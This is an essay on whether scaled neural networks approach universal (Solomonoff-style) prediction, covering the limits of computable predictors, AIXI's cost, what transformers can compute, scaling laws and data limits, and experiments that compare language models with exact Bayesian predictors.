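Scaling that lowers the average loss also lowers η, and with it the average excess error under the training mixture. This supports what the argument from scale claims about typical performance. As Li and Teng suggest, it may also explain why models do well on broad benchmarks but still fail on unusual tasks, though their work is theoretical and does not test this explanation on trained networks.

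The guarantee for individual sources improves much more slowly. If η × 2^K must stay below 1, a predictor with η = 0.01 covers sources of up to about 6.6 bits. Each halving of η adds only one bit of coverage, so a gap a thousand times smaller would cover sources of up to about 16.6 bits. Closing the gap entirely would protect every source, but no realistic reduction in average loss protects rare, complex ones in the worst case.

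The same applies to rare contexts. Suwandi shows that if the training distribution reaches some history with probability p, the gap from that point on can be as large as η/p. A model may therefore be nearly perfect on average and still predict badly after an unusual prompt.

Li and Teng propose two changes to the training objective. If developers can sort the training data into categories, they can minimise the excess loss of the worst category instead of the average. The guarantee for each category then no longer depends on its share of the data, and the network needs no category labels when people use it. Developers could also penalise large losses more heavily by averaging the square of each sequence's log-loss. This replaces the term η/w with its square root but adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. With this objective, η measures a different gap, and the best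 predictor is no longer exactly the Bayesian mixture.

### Are trained networks like the worst case?

The altered predictor matches the mixture everywhere except after one prefix, where it fails to predict another 0 even after thousands in a row. A network uses the same weights in every context, so if it has learned to continue a run of 0s elsewhere, it is unlikely to lose that ability after one prefix. The theorem allows errors to be concentrated in this way, but the errors of trained networks may be spread much more evenly.

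Some experiments support this reply. Feder and Urbanke tested their transformers separately on four settings of one source family. For the largest models, the gap to the exact Bayesian predictor stayed below 0.007 bits per token in every setting over the first 64 tokens. In another test, they replaced parts of a source after the first 256 symbols of a sequence, a kind of change the transformers had not seen in training. Based on the exact predictor's behaviour, replacing two components should add 0.345 bits of regret, twice as much as replacing one. The transformer's extra regret was 0.350 bits. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a transformer that closely tracked the exact mixture on several families of regression tasks. But the four settings in the first test were common in training, each with a prior weight of one in nine, so the 1/w penalty would hardly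 show.

Chen and colleagues also provide theoretical support by studying how often a model gives a response less than 1/N of its true probability. A small KL divergence limits how often this can happen, but they show that the limit is tight only for specially chosen pairs of models. For models trained by next-token prediction, they prove a better limit that does not depend on sequence length in the same way. Suppose an outcome has a probability of one in 1,000 and never occurs in 500 training examples. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it zero probability, so the model's KL divergence from the source is infinite, but the outcome occurs only once in 1,000 cases on average. The rate of such errors is still an average over the training distribution, so it can also be low when the model fails on a very rare source.

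Ma and Wang (2025) prove in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* that transformers trained on mixtures of easy and hard tasks still learn at the best possible rates when the test distribution shifts moderately. They measure the shift by the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average squared ratio between test and training probabilities, not on the largest ratio. If the test uses a single source with weight w in the training mixture, the divergence is 1/w − 1. For a weight of 2^−20, that is about a million, which is too large to count as a moderate shift.

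Networks can also differ sharply from the exact predictor, as Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers did beyond their training length. That failure occurred where the training data gave no information, while Li and Teng's theorem concerns sources that appear in training, but rarely. A direct test would train a network on sources with known weights w, from one half down to one in a million, and measure its excess error on each. The error should grow roughly as 1/w if the worst case is typical, and much more slowly if networks apply what they learn from common sources to rare ones.

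## Is there a ceiling in computation, architecture, data or cost?

Lower average loss narrows the gap between a network and the ideal mixture, but the loss could stop falling. Computability theory limits every predictor that a machine can run. The transformer's design, the supply of data and the cost of each further improvement may also impose limits, though developers may be able to overcome these last three with different designs or more spending.

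### Every computable predictor fails on some sequence

Putnam's argument against a universal method of prediction also limits how much any one predictor can learn. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), applies it to programs that read a string of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. For any such program p, define a sequence by always writing the opposite of the guess:

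$$x_{n+1} \;=\; 1 - p(x_{1:n})$$

For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always expects the last symbol to repeat gets every symbol of 101010… wrong.

A program that runs p and flips its answers is only a few instructions longer than p, so the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant. Now suppose that p eventually learns to predict every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. The sequence that defeats p must then have a complexity above n, which gives

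$$K(p) \;>\; n - c$$

A computable predictor that can learn every sequence of up to a million bits of complexity must be about a million bits long itself, even with unlimited time and data. So no short computable predictor can match the generality of Solomonoff's one-line formula.

Legg also describes a predictor that nearly reaches this bound. It contains a large number h, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next symbol, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed far enough, then copies the next symbol from one whose output matches the data so far. For n = 1,000, h takes about 1,021 bits to write down. But no general procedure can calculate h, so the proof shows that this predictor exists without showing how to build it.

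A trained network is the output of a program made up of the training script, the data and a random seed, so its complexity is at most the length of that program. Training for longer or enlarging the network adds only the few bits needed to write down the new settings. The theorem therefore implies that extra computation on the same data can't keep raising the level of complexity up to which a network learns everything, although new data might. This hard limit applies to every computable method.

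However, the sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose first n symbols some program can print in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. For 300 symbols, that limit is about 2 × 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anyone is unlikely to need predictions for sequences that take longer to compute.

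The short predictor is no more practical. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. For n = 50, the total is about 5 × 10^30 steps, which would take about 160,000 years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second. The obstacle for sequences that anyone could generate is therefore the predictor's running time rather than its length.

Legg's last theorem shows that any consistent system of axioms has a complexity threshold, probably around 1,000 bits. For any n above it, nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If such proofs existed for every n, a short program could search through all proofs and print the first predictor proven to learn all those sequences. The program needs only about log₂ n bits plus a constant, but the predictor it prints must have a complexity of about n, which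 is a contradiction when n is large. If scaling produced a predictor this general, its developers would have to rely on experiments to find out.

### Improvement with no guaranteed speed

Approximations of the Solomonoff predictor M improve with computation, but no program can calculate, for every sequence and desired precision, how much computation is enough. If one could, running the approximation for that many steps would make M computable. Putnam's argument would then give a computable sequence on which M loses about one bit per symbol forever. But M's total loss on any computable sequence is finite, so no such program exists.

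The number of steps needed for a given precision therefore has no computable upper bound, not even one as large as 2^(2^n). The approximation provably converges, but a millionfold increase in computation could still make no visible difference.

AIXI is even harder to compute. *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that no procedure converges to AIXI's exact choices under the usual definition. One reason is that two actions can have exactly the same expected reward, and it is hard to tell a tie from a very small difference. Another is that, for an endless future, the usual definition counts only environments that never stop responding. Leike and Hutter avoid both problems by changing the definition of value and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. There is a procedure that converges to this weaker agent, though its user never knows whether it has run long enough.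 They regard such convergence as the minimum requirement for an ideal that can guide practical research. The normalised version of M, which Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks learn to approximate, also meets this requirement, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* notes.

AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, has a known running time. Hutter describes the algorithm in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The user chooses a maximum program length l, a maximum time t per cycle and a proof length l_P.

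1. AIXItl writes out every string of l_P bits and keeps those that prove that some program never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

Judged by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program that stays within the limits and has such a proof. A one-time proof search takes about l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, and each cycle after that takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. Suppose l is 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, and each program runs for a microsecond. A single action then takes about 4 × 10^16 years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. The proof search takes even longer, because a proof about a program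 is usually longer than the program.

Each extra bit of program length doubles the computation AIXItl needs. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute, which combines better hardware, larger investments and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold per year. At that rate, AIXItl could consider programs 3.3 bits longer each year. After a decade, the programs could be 33 bits longer, which is about four characters of text.

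Neural networks avoid this cost because gradient descent does not enumerate programs, but they also lose the guarantee that comes with enumeration.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer processes all the tokens in its context in parallel, one layer after another. Its number of layers is fixed, so it takes the same number of sequential steps for ten tokens as for a million. Complexity theorists therefore compare it to a shallow circuit.

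The relevant class, *TC⁰*, contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with constant depth and at most polynomial size as the input grows. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and connect the circuits. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages over many positions.

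Most researchers believe that TC⁰ excludes many long computations in which each step depends on the one before, but nobody has proved this. Kolaitis and Sengupta list as an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

If the common belief is right, a fixed-depth network has a ceiling in pretraining, where it predicts each token in one pass. Suppose a document contains a program followed by its output after a million steps, without the intermediate steps. The network may be unable to predict that output no matter how wide it is or how long it trains, so part of its excess loss would never disappear. Finzi and colleagues' models similarly struggled to predict 48 steps of a cellular automaton at once.

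With *chain of thought*, a model writes out intermediate steps. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a longer answer allows more successive steps of computation. The table summarises results that Kolaitis and Sengupta report for an input of length n. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved many of these results, including the polynomial case.

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
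|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The proofs use the tokens as a record of a Turing machine's moves. To find the symbol the machine is reading, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the current position on the tape, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. The results for linear and polynomial lengths assume an idealised form of attention that averages only over the positions with the highest scores.

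A model can also take more steps by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, without generating intermediate text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such looped transformers can perform any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

Chain of thought does not make any one real network universal, because the network's numbers have fixed precision. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single network with fixed precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with chain of thought. For example, the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers. With limited precision, the network's position codes eventually repeat and very small attention weights round to zero, so it can't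 get every sum right. The earlier theorems avoid this problem by letting the precision grow with the input.

Qiao and colleagues also study networks with unlimited precision. In a network with L layers, they show, changing one earlier token in an input of length n changes the next output by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where C depends on the network. The bound tends to zero, so on long enough inputs the network can't confidently give different answers when a single digit differs. But "long enough" can be extremely long. If L is 80 and C is 1, the bound stays above 1 until the input reaches about 10^212 tokens. The theorem rules out perfect performance on inputs of unlimited length, but for a deep network it implies nothing about inputs of realistic length.

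External memory removes the limit. Qiao and colleagues define an agent in which one transformer determines whether to stop, another carries out the next step, and simple tools read and write a memory of unlimited size. They prove that every Turing machine has an agent of this kind that reproduces its output, even with limited precision. Each pass through the agent's loop simulates one step of the machine, so the transformers only have to apply a finite table of rules.

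They tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. In one condition, a language model had to solve the whole expression in a single response, which could include written reasoning. In the other, the model acted as an agent, repeatedly choosing an operator and calculating its result while a program stored the shortened expression. At 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher than the single response's by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, the agent was sometimes only as accurate or less accurate, because each extra call could introduce a mistake.

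The limited depth of a single pass is therefore specific to one design, and developers already work around it by having models write out their reasoning and use tools. But being able to run any program is a weak requirement, which ordinary computers met long ago. These theorems also prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

### The scaling law and its floor

Experiments give a better idea of what improvement costs. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the final losses of many training runs. It became known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained. As *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) explains, it has the form

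$$L(N,D) \;=\; E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where N is the number of parameters (the network's weights), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. The second term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E.

With the 2022 estimate of a = 0.34, halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 870 times as many. A 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues raised the exponent to 0.348, which lowers the factor for halving to 7.3.

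Developers also have to reduce the data term. If its exponent is similar, halving both terms takes about 7.7 times the parameters and 7.7 times the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it rises about 59-fold. At unchanged prices, a $100 million training run would become a $5.9 billion one, and the next halving would bring the cost to about $350 billion. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold per year over the past decade. At that rate, compute grows enough for one halving about every three years. The formula has no point at which improvement stops, but each halving costs far more than the last.

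A high value of the constant E does not imply low ability, even though E looks more like a ceiling. *Active Budget Allocation* interprets E as the entropy of natural text, which is a property of the data, not the model. Suppose half the tokens in a corpus are fair coin flips and the other half are correct answers to difficult problems, each determined by the preceding text. The entropy is half a bit per token, and a predictor that reaches this floor solves every problem. If the corpus contained only coin flips, the floor would be one bit per token, and a predictor that reached it would have learned nothing useful.

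A small gap between a model's loss and the minimum can also correspond to a large difference in ability. If one token in 1,000 depends on a hard inference, and the model's loss is three bits above the minimum on those tokens alone, its average loss is only 0.003 bits per token above the minimum.

The fitted value of E need not equal the entropy either. If a fixed-depth network can't predict certain tokens at any width, fitting a formula to such networks will include that loss in E. The value also depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found that the Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor for computer code, while another formula, Farseer, gave one close to zero. The paper argues that a floor near zero may be more accurate for models with long contexts, because a long passage of code usually occurs only once and so has only one observed continuation. This doesn't follow,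 because a passage that occurs once in a finite sample can still have several possible continuations. A run of 100 fair coin flips will almost never occur twice in a data set, but the next flip still has an entropy of one bit.

Researchers are still revising the law. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that, on one large set of training runs, cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds, but by only about 6% for the most distant extrapolations. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) adds that near the floor, the Chinchilla formula predicts almost the same loss for every sensible combination of model size and data, so it no longer helps developers choose one. The fits are useful within a limited range of scales, but they do not establish where the loss would finally settle.

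### Running out of text

The data term can become a ceiling on its own. If D stops growing, B/D^b stays constant, and adding parameters cannot bring the loss below E + B/D^b. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models are growing faster than the amount of new text worth training on. Images, audio and video would extend the supply, but people may not produce them fast enough either.

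Developers can generate more data, but Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that repeatedly training each model directly on the previous one's output leads to a plateau or even to worse models. They see more promise in using extra computation to improve a model's outputs before training on them. The game-playing program AlphaZero did this by using search to find better moves than its network would have chosen, then training the network on the results. Simulations and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, can also turn computation into data.

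Legg's theorem limits what generated data can add. If a short program produces all of the data without outside input, the data has low complexity, and so does any network trained on it. But generated data can still contain the results of long computations, which saves a model from repeating them. Achille and Soatto's work suggests that a proof that took a week to find can make the next one much quicker to find. Whether generated data can fully replace human text is an open question, and the answer probably varies by field, because a proof or a program is easier to check than an essay.

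Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, later stages of training, often with synthetic tasks and reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much compute as general pretraining, or more. They also expect model sizes to grow more slowly, because very large models make long reasoning expensive. Progress in 2026 therefore depends on more than the variables in the Chinchilla law, and a slowdown in pretraining would not necessarily slow AI progress overall.

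Human text may also limit a model to human concepts. The report calls this the *abstraction barrier* and illustrates it with a thought experiment: a model trained on an equally large amount of text from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental result. The report also mentions an AI-constructed proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Models can therefore produce important results that are absent from their training data, but a new proof need not involve a new basic concept, so it remains open whether models can go beyond human concepts.

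### Search, physics and complexity

Learning and planning can both be described as search, but Genewein and colleagues argue that more computation cannot in practice make up for every weakness in a method, because brute-force search fails "in virtually all non-toy domains, including chess". Strong chess programs search only a tiny part of the game tree and rely on learned estimates of which positions are good. Hutter makes a similar point about a simpler relative of AIXItl. It provably beats any brute-force chess player that takes a given time per move, but even ignoring its enormous running time, this guarantee is worth little because brute-force players are very poor.

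The assumptions that make search feasible can also create a ceiling, because extra computation can't help if those assumptions exclude the truth from the start. Genewein and colleagues conclude that scaling a given design works up to a point, after which further progress requires new ideas. They don't think pretraining alone is enough even for human-level AI. But they suggest that large groups of human-level systems might achieve superhuman results through numbers and speed, even if no single system improved.

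Physical law limits any system. Signals can't travel faster than light, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Erasing a bit also requires a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. If testing a program erased just one bit, testing every 200-bit program would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about 380,000 years. This rules out blind search on ordinary hardware, even through programs of only 25 bytes. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time, so faster computation can't make a slow chemical reaction finish sooner.

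Complexity theory also sets limits, but mostly on exact solutions in the worst case. No foreseeable computer will play provably perfect chess, yet programs that use approximations play far better than people. To rule out a practical ability, we would need to know that the problem has no good approximate solution either, and few such results exist. Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems, we may have to find an approximation and run it to learn how good it is and what resources it needs.

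## What tests of trained language models show

The limits on computation, data and cost leave open how close today's models already come to universal prediction. Small networks trained on artificial sources can match exact Bayesian algorithms, but language models are far larger and learn from human text, and nobody can write down the exact mixture for that text. Researchers have therefore tested trained language models on data whose structure they understand better, starting with ordinary files that a text model has no obvious reason to compress well.

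### Compressing images and sound with a text model

Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, the DeepMind model the scaling law is named after, which was trained on websites, books and code. They split a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech into 2,048-byte pieces. Chinchilla predicted each piece from beginning to end, and an arithmetic coder used the predictions to compress it. Because the model's weights were fixed, it could adapt to images or sound only within each piece.

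The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original. LZMA2, the general-purpose compression method in the program 7-Zip, had the advantage of working on the whole gigabyte at once.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Image patches | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 |
| Transformer trained only on Wikipedia, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
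| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion weights | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 101.6 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

The largest Chinchilla also beat the specialised formats PNG, which compressed the image patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, which compressed the speech to 30.3%. The abstract of Delétang and colleagues' paper lists 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech for Chinchilla, which is lower than in the results table of the same version, but Chinchilla beats both formats on either set of figures.

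Chinchilla reads text, and half of the 256 possible byte values are not valid ASCII characters. Delétang and colleagues therefore removed the last bit of every byte in the image and speech files before giving them to the model. They stored the removed bits uncompressed, which accounts for 12.5 percentage points of Chinchilla's compression rates on these files. The model compressed the other seven bits of each speech byte to about a tenth of their size.

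In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues count such results as evidence that pretraining goes beyond statistical matching. The results do show that a model can adapt to data very different from its training text, and that larger models adapt better. But neighbouring pixels and successive sound samples tend to have similar values, so a predictor can save many bits by learning that the next number will probably be close to the last few. PNG and FLAC rely on much the same regularity. Beating them is evidence of a broad prior, but it doesn't show that the model can find an arbitrary short program behind its data.

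Size alone doesn't produce this breadth. The small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made images and speech larger instead of smaller. Increasing their size from 200,000 to 3.2 million weights improved their compression rate on Wikipedia from 30.9% to 17.0%, but worsened it on speech and on images, where it rose from 194.0% to 215.8%.

### Counting the model's own size

The rates in the table do not count the size of the model. Delétang and colleagues also report an *adjusted* rate, which adds two bytes for every weight. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, so its adjusted rate on a gigabyte of images is 14,048%. It would need to compress about 1.4 terabytes of images before its output and weights together were smaller than LZMA2's output.

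For each amount of data, some model size therefore gives the best adjusted rate. A larger model predicts better, but past some point its extra weights take more bits than they save. Delétang and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers tested on Wikipedia samples of different sizes, and the best model size grew with the sample.

The adjusted rate shows whether the weights are part of a short description of this particular gigabyte. They are not, because Chinchilla learned them from a different and much larger body of text. The raw rate measures prediction in context, which is all that the theory of amortised prediction covers, so a poor adjusted rate is not evidence against that theory.

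Much smaller networks can beat standard compressors on the adjusted rate too. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained transformers with millions of weights on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images, audio or combinations of these. A network with five million weights takes up 10 megabytes, which adds only one percentage point to the rate on a gigabyte of data. Even with their own size included, the networks compressed new data of the kinds they had trained on better than gzip, LZMA2, PNG, FLAC and the newer image format JPEG-XL. The best one compressed audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC.

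These networks did well on several kinds of data if they had trained on all of them, but they generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not seen. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues contrast this with large language models. The difference could come from size or from the variety of web text, which includes tables, code and lists of numbers as well as prose. The two papers don't separate these explanations. To do that, someone would have to train a large network on narrow data and a small one on web text and compare their transfer.

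Chinchilla is also an old model. Repeating the test on the newest commercial systems is difficult because an arithmetic coder needs the model's probabilities, which many companies no longer provide.

### Digit streams from simple programs

The shortest programs for image and speech files are unknown, so we can't tell from a compression rate how far a model is from the ideal. Zenil and colleagues instead used a class of programs small enough to average exactly. They base their claim about existing language models on this test of 26 models, using measurements from a companion study by Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and Zenil.

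The class contains 177,591 programs that print endless streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat one digit or a block of up to five digits. Others compute each digit from the previous one or two by a fixed rule. A program's prior weight halves with every extra bit of length. "Print 1 forever" takes 3.58 bits, "repeat 01" takes 6.17, and a rule that uses the previous two digits takes 20.43. The simplest programs therefore have about 117,000 times the weight of the most complicated ones.

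The test compares the models with a much cruder predictor, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which treats every stream as throws of a loaded three-sided die. If a digit has occurred m times in n throws, KT gives it a probability of (m + ½)/(n + 3/2) on the next one. Now suppose that a Bayesian mixture includes KT among its hypotheses with a weight of 0.10. By the usual argument, the mixture's probability for any stream x is at least a tenth of KT's, so

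$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mathrm{KT}(x) + \log_2\frac{1}{0.10} \;=\; -\log_2 \mathrm{KT}(x) + 3.32$$

Such a mixture can never be more than 3.32 bits worse than KT, however long the stream is. Zenil and colleagues built a reference mixture that came within a hundredth of a bit of this limit on its worst stream.

They then tested 26 open models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights. Each model read a stream one digit at a time, with no instructions. They rescaled its probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 to sum to one. After 24 digits, every model trailed KT by more than 3.32 bits on its worst stream. The smallest shortfall was 4.5 bits, for a model with 27 billion weights. The median was 36.5 bits and the largest was 128.

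The typical model's largest shortfall was greater than that of a predictor that learns nothing and always gives each digit a probability of one third. That predictor falls furthest behind KT when a single digit repeats, using 38.0 bits for 24 digits compared with KT's 5.6, a shortfall of 32.4 bits. A shortfall of 128 bits means that the model gave the digits that occurred an average probability of about 1/40 or less, so it was making confident mistakes.

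The number 3.32 is less important, because it follows from giving KT a weight of 0.10. The Solomonoff predictor need not meet it, since its guarantee relative to KT depends on the length of a program for KT, which would be far more than four bits on an ordinary machine. Zenil and colleagues accept that a model could stay within a larger constant.

A better test is whether the shortfall stops growing, as it must for any mixture that includes KT. Zenil and colleagues extended the streams to 256 digits for six models. For three models, the shortfall levelled off, at about 7 to 8 bits for two and 12 to 13 bits for the third, as would be expected from mixtures that gave KT a weight between 2^−13 and 2^−7. For the other three, it kept growing, roughly as n^0.26 to n^0.59, with no sign of the guaranteed limit, though 256 digits are too few to rule out that it would level off later.

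A further check tested whether any weighted mixture of the 177,591 programs could produce each model's predictions. No mixture could in 80 of 91 tests, and measurement noise was too large to tell in the other 11. This result is little evidence for or against universality, because the Solomonoff predictor would fail the check too. Every program in the class is deterministic, so a mixture of them gives zero probability to any stream that none of them prints. The Solomonoff predictor gives some of those streams a positive probability because it also considers programs outside the class.

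A small network that Zenil and colleagues trained on samples from the class has the same problem. It trailed KT by 112.4 bits and was still falling further behind. If its training streams came only from those programs, the exact mixture over its training data would do even worse on a stream outside the class, with an infinite loss. The network's failure would then be what Bayesian theory predicts for a source with no weight in training.

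### No clear effect of size

Zenil and colleagues tested for an effect of scale by measuring how each model's loss depends on the length of the program that produces a stream. They scored this dependence so that 0 matches the exact mixture and 1 matches KT, which ignores program length. The score fell from 1.42 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.08 for the largest, which looks like progress towards the mixture, but it rose from 0.70 to 1.63 in the Gemma 4 family.

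Neither trend is reliable. When Zenil and colleagues put a space after each digit, most of the improvement in the Qwen family disappeared, except for the step to the largest model, and one Gemma model's value changed from 2.47 to −1.74. A property of the model's reasoning about programs should not depend on spaces. The values also tended to follow the probability the model gave to tokens other than the three digits. The rescaling discards this probability, which reached 83% for one model. Zenil and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish an effect of scale in either direction.

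This leaves the argument from scale more untested than refuted. All 26 models are small by current standards. A bare stream of 0s, 1s and 2s is also an unusual document, and a model trained on web text may reasonably predict that it will turn into a date, a table or code. In theory, an approximate predictor can have low average loss and still do badly on sources that are rare in its training data. The test can't distinguish a model that lacks a general prior over programs from one that has such a prior but gives these streams little weight.

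### Larger models and an exact posterior

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) extended the approach to much larger models, including commercial ones, and to a machine that can run any program. The machine, called F, is closely related to BrainPhoque and has five instructions and a row of bits as its memory. Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, gave shorter programs more weight, and calculated the exact Bayesian prediction for each task.

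In one kind of task, the model is given up to eight examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and must predict the output for a new input. In the other, it is given the beginning of a program's output and must predict whether the next symbol is a 0, a 1 or the end. The prompt includes the fact that a single fixed program produced the data, but no description of the machine or the weights.

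The models often gave the right answer, but their probabilities were far from the exact ones. The best model reached 92% accuracy after eight examples, and larger models tended to be more accurate. Ozelim and Zenil scored the probabilities on a scale from 0 for the worst possible predictor to 1 for the exact posterior. A predictor that gives 0, 1 and "end" equal probabilities at every step scores ½. Of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 scored below ½, and scores did not improve with model size. For example, a version of GPT-5.6 was 86% accurate but scored 0.33.

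Much of this gap comes from predicting when the output ends, which accounts for 89% of the divergence in the second kind of task. Across 24 models that Ozelim and Zenil tested through online services, the median probability of "end" before the first symbol was still 0.44, although the output can't end there. They suspect that this comes from the chat format, in which models often produce a marker that ends their turn. The reference was also inaccurate about endings, because the researchers had selected outputs of certain lengths. When it gave "end" a probability of at least 0.5, the output ended only 20% of the time. They therefore also compared the predictions for 0 and 1 alone. In 69 of 80 test runs, the models' predictions were still further from the exact posterior than equal probabilities for 0 and 1 were.

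The more serious difficulty is the choice of machine. Thirteen instructions from a set of five contain about 30 bits, and an interpreter that translates between F and another universal machine could easily be that long, so the invariance theorem guarantees almost nothing for programs this short. A Solomonoff predictor built on Python might also score badly, because it would assign high probability to different programs. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge this and do not treat distance from their reference as a sign of irrationality.

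They also looked for failures that depend less on the choice of machine. By the regret bound, a Bayesian mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits in total on the output of a deterministic program with prior weight w. In 87% of about 24,000 tests, the models' total loss exceeded 10 bits, so a mixture that behaved like them would have to give the true program a weight below 1/1,024. This is consistent with a universal prior, since many would give the program much less weight. The result is still poor because assigning equal probability to the three options would lose about 10.3 bits on average.

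Another check uses the answers instead of the probabilities. If a Bayesian predictor knows that the examples contain no errors, each new example eliminates some wrong programs and never lowers the probability of the true one. The predictor can still switch from a right answer to a wrong one early on, while heavily weighted wrong programs survive, but this should become rare as examples accumulate. The exact predictor lost a right answer 46 times and gained one 406 times, and it later recovered every one it had lost. The language models lost right answers 6,545 times and gained them 13,702 times. When a model had solved a task at some point, its answer after eight examples was wrong 24% of the time.

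Among the models tested through online services, 41% of wrong answers copied the output of one of the examples, and the share rose to 70% after eight examples. This looks much more like pattern completion than a search through programs. Training after pretraining may be partly responsible. The base version of the 14-billion-weight model Ministral 3, which was pretrained only, lost a right answer 9 times, while the instruction-tuned version did so 39 times and the reasoning version 54 times. A second model family showed the same order. Tests of commercial chatbots may therefore underestimate how consistent their pretrained versions were.

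In an informal experiment in the forum post *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff*, larger models were also not consistently better, although they had a slight advantage on long sequences. The post suggests that larger models might be better at this kind of prediction but need more of the sequence to detect that the task calls for it. If so, tests with a few dozen symbols would miss most of the benefit of scale.

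### The martingale test

Another way to avoid choosing a machine is to test a property that every Bayesian predictor must have. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests one called the *martingale property*, using data whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated flips of one coin. A Bayesian predictor can't learn anything about the coin from flips it generates itself. If it generates flips according to its own probabilities and treats them as real, its prediction may move up or down, but the average of its new predictions over all the flips it could have generated must equal its original prediction.

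For example, Laplace's formula gives a probability of 8/12 for another head after seven heads in ten flips. Adding an imagined head to the data raises this probability to 9/13, and adding an imagined tail lowers it to 8/13. The weighted average is (8/12) × (9/13) + (4/12) × (8/13) = 8/12, the same as the original probability.

Falck and colleagues illustrate why this could matter with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company might use a language model to simulate the other 50, then decide from the outcome whether to stop the trial. If the model's predictions drift as it reads its own simulated patients, the decision depends on how many it has simulated and in what order, even though the simulated patients add no new information.

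Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The property held in some settings over short simulations, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian predictor's does. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network, so the violations show an approximation gap. This is correct, but it means no single violation could count against the theory. The size of the gap is what matters, and a yes-or-no test does not measure it.

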